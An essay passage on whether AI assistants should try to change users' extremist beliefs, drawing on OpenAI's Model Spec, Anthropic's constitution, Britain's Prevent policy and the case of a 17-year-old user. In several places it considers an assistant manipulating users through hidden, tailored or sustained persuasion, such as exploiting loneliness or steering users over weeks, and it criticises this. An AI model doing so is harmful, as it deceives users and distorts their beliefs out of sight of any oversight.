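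Scale makes a mistake more serious. If an assistant with 100 million users changed the mind of one in a hundred on a political question, it would move a million people in the same direction. A thousand counselors would at least make different mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a model that nudges people toward its own views could affect society far more than an individual who does the same. Mill feared this kind of pressure too, and thought prevailing opinion could oppress people as effectively as the law.

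Open argument doesn't require a mandate. Newspapers and EXIT-Germany may argue against neo-Nazism although nobody elected them, so the fact that nobody elected the company behind an assistant is not a strong objection by itself. But anyone can read a newspaper's editorials and write a reply, while an assistant's arguments are private and differ from one user to the next. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether it treats left-wing and right-wing users alike.

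Askell and colleagues suggest judging whether a use of power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the powerful to account, and whether they act openly. They wrote these questions mainly to help Claude recognize illegitimate power grabs, but the questions also apply to AI companies that influence opinion.

The companies do best on openness. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish frameworks for how their models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that increasingly capable models need a clear public one. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says Anthropic's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency and accountability, since secrecy is the norm in many digital fields, but he also thinks it could have been more transparent.

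They do less well on process and accountability. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, but conceded that the results did not yet reflect broad perspectives. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made several improvements in September 2025 based on public input. Some consultation is better than none, but the company still chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers. A user who thinks the assistant has wrongly treated them as an extremist has no independent body to appeal to.

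The objection therefore holds against hidden or sustained attempts to change beliefs, because outsiders can't see or correct a company's mistakes. But it doesn't show that an assistant should keep quiet when a user says something false.

### The example of Prevent

Britain's Prevent policy shows how hard it is, even for an elected government, to decide fairly what counts as extreme. In January 2020, *The Guardian* revealed that a regional counter-terrorism police unit had listed the climate movement Extinction Rebellion in a guide to extremist ideologies. The guide was meant to help teachers and others decide when to refer young people to Prevent. The police withdrew it and called the listing an error of judgment.

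Critics on the right also thought officials drew the line unfairly. William Shawcross, who led an official review published in 2023, broadly supported Prevent but concluded that it applied a double standard. He wrote that its threshold for right-wing extremism was so low that it included mildly controversial mainstream commentary, while its threshold for Islamism was too high. Many civil liberties and Muslim groups had boycotted the review because they considered Shawcross biased.

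The government replies that Prevent exists to safeguard people, much as other services protect children from gangs, and not to stop debate. The High Court accepted part of this reply in 2017, when the activist Salman Butt challenged official guidance on Prevent. It held that the guidance covers nonviolent extremism only if it risks drawing people into terrorism. But in 2019 the Court of Appeal found one paragraph of the guidance for universities unlawful because it didn't give a balanced account of their duty to protect free speech.

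The reply is convincing for Channel's support, which people can turn down. It is less convincing for referrals, which a teacher can make without the person's agreement and which some people experience as an accusation. The phrase "risks drawing people into terrorism" also leaves officials much room for judgment, as the Extinction Rebellion guide showed.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake in its training or hidden instructions. A newspaper, an official review and the courts exposed Prevent's mistakes, but a user wouldn't know that the assistant treated other users differently, and no judge would review the instruction. The company therefore has a strong reason to publish its rules and let outside researchers test them with users of different politics.

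### Two rules that pull against each other

OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains a version of this problem. OpenAI bars its models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group, but also asks them to discourage extremist involvement. Both rules have the highest authority, and when two such rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction", which would leave B's claim unanswered.

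OpenAI illustrates its persuasion rule with a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his view. In the approved answer, the assistant declines to tailor its persuasion to him, but gives him information on subjects he cares about and the general case for the other candidate. Both a flat refusal and an argument against Candidate X tailored to him would break the rules. OpenAI explains that if the assistant tailored its persuasion to anyone who asked, people could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

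The obvious way to reconcile the two rules is to limit the one on extremism to violence. Its heading already refers to "extremist agendas that promote violence". B could write three different things:

- "I'm thinking of joining a group that burns down migrants' homes." The assistant should discourage this, because it concerns violence.
- "Migrants are part of a plan to replace us." This is a factual claim, and OpenAI wants factual answers to follow the evidence. The assistant can say that the claim is false.
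- "I want a government that stops immigration." This is a political view, which the assistant should leave to B. If asked, it can give the main arguments on each side.

This resolves most of the conflict. An assistant can contradict B's conspiracy theory without trying to change how B will vote, and it doesn't need to talk a calm monarchist or a strict religious believer out of anything.

Tailoring remains a problem because the debunking dialogues worked by answering each person's own reasons. If B asks to go through the evidence for a replacement plot, an assistant could justify answering B's reasons because the question is factual, but the theory is also political. OpenAI says that a model may explain that a theory has no factual support but should not "try to persuade the user". Taken strictly, that would allow the assistant to correct B but not to hold a debunking dialogue.

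The violence limit also doesn't settle which violence counts. People who support armed resistance to an occupying army promote violence in the ordinary sense, and so do people who support the army. An assistant can object only to attacks on civilians, which would cover most terrorism without deciding who is right in every such conflict, but it will still have to make some political judgments.

Suppose a worried mother asks an assistant for help writing to her son, who believes the replacement theory. OpenAI would rightly stop the assistant from exploiting the son's insecurities, as it does in an example about a neighbor's vote. An honest letter that answers his reasons should be allowed, but it too is aimed at one person's political beliefs. OpenAI could clarify the rule by defining manipulation in terms of methods such as deceit and pressure, instead of treating every message for a particular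 person as suspect.

These quotations come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI mentions no change to either rule in its notes on those updates, though it also refers to smaller edits.

### Silence, honesty and users who would welcome it

One reply to all these objections is that an assistant can't avoid influencing people. If it corrects the dates in B's essay but ignores a sentence about a plot to replace the population, B may conclude that the sentence is fine. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that somebody has to pick an arrangement, and every arrangement makes some choices more likely.

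This is a good answer to anyone who thinks silence is neutral, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. Cafeteria staff have to put some food at eye level, but they don't have to study each student's weaknesses and rearrange the shelves accordingly. Similarly, the assistant has to respond to B's sentence somehow, but it can do so without starting a campaign to change B's views.

Another reply is that an honest conversation partner says when they disagree. Askell and colleagues call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". They want Claude to share its assessment even when the user won't like it. That standard justifies telling B that the theory is false and telling D that the attack would be wrong.

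The comparison with a friend is less convincing when the disagreement is about values. A friend might tell B that immigration has been good for the country, and nobody would object. But Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. A friend is one of many people B hears from, while an assistant could give the same opinion to millions. OpenAI likewise wants its models to present several perspectives on most moral questions, with an exception for fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery. That exception matters here because many extremist ideologies defend such violations.

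Some users would also welcome an attempt to change their minds, and people who have left extremist groups often wish they had left earlier. But gratitude afterwards can't replace consent, and the Cambridge-Somerville study showed that it isn't good evidence of benefit either. The assistant can't know in advance who will be grateful, but it can ask users whether they want their beliefs tested. If they do, the objections from paternalism and manipulation largely disappear.

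### What changes when the user is 17

B is a minor, which seems to strengthen the case for intervening. Mill applied the harm principle only to adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he placed the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism toward a child, but on those who want to interfere when the person is an adult of sound mind.

Companies already treat minors differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. In its notes on the update, OpenAI says its models should respond to credible risks by intervening early and encouraging teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT to which the company automatically assigns anyone it estimates to be under 18. Some of its features are mildly paternalistic.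 For example, if a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, ChatGPT can redirect them to a mode that works through the problem step by step.

The same approach would suit B's essay. The assistant could ask what evidence B has for the claim about replacement and whether a history teacher would accept it. These questions would help B with the essay, and B could see why the assistant was asking them.

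A user's youth doesn't justify the hidden methods. Teenagers may be easier to manipulate than adults, so they need more protection from an assistant that exploits loneliness or steers them over weeks. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers or imply that it has feelings. The duty to protect children belongs mainly to their parents, schools and public services. A company that offers a homework assistant has some responsibility for its young users but is not their guardian.

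At 17, B is also close to adulthood. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, children have freedom of thought, and parents should guide them in a way that fits their growing capacities. By that standard, B should get more guidance than a 30-year-old and more freedom to disagree than an 8-year-old.

Telling B's parents would be a much larger step. OpenAI sends safety notifications to parents with linked accounts only in limited high-risk situations. A conspiracy theory in an essay shouldn't qualify. B's parents might share the theory or punish B for it, and B would then have one fewer place to discuss it. If B starts talking about hurting someone, protecting that person becomes another reason to tell an adult.
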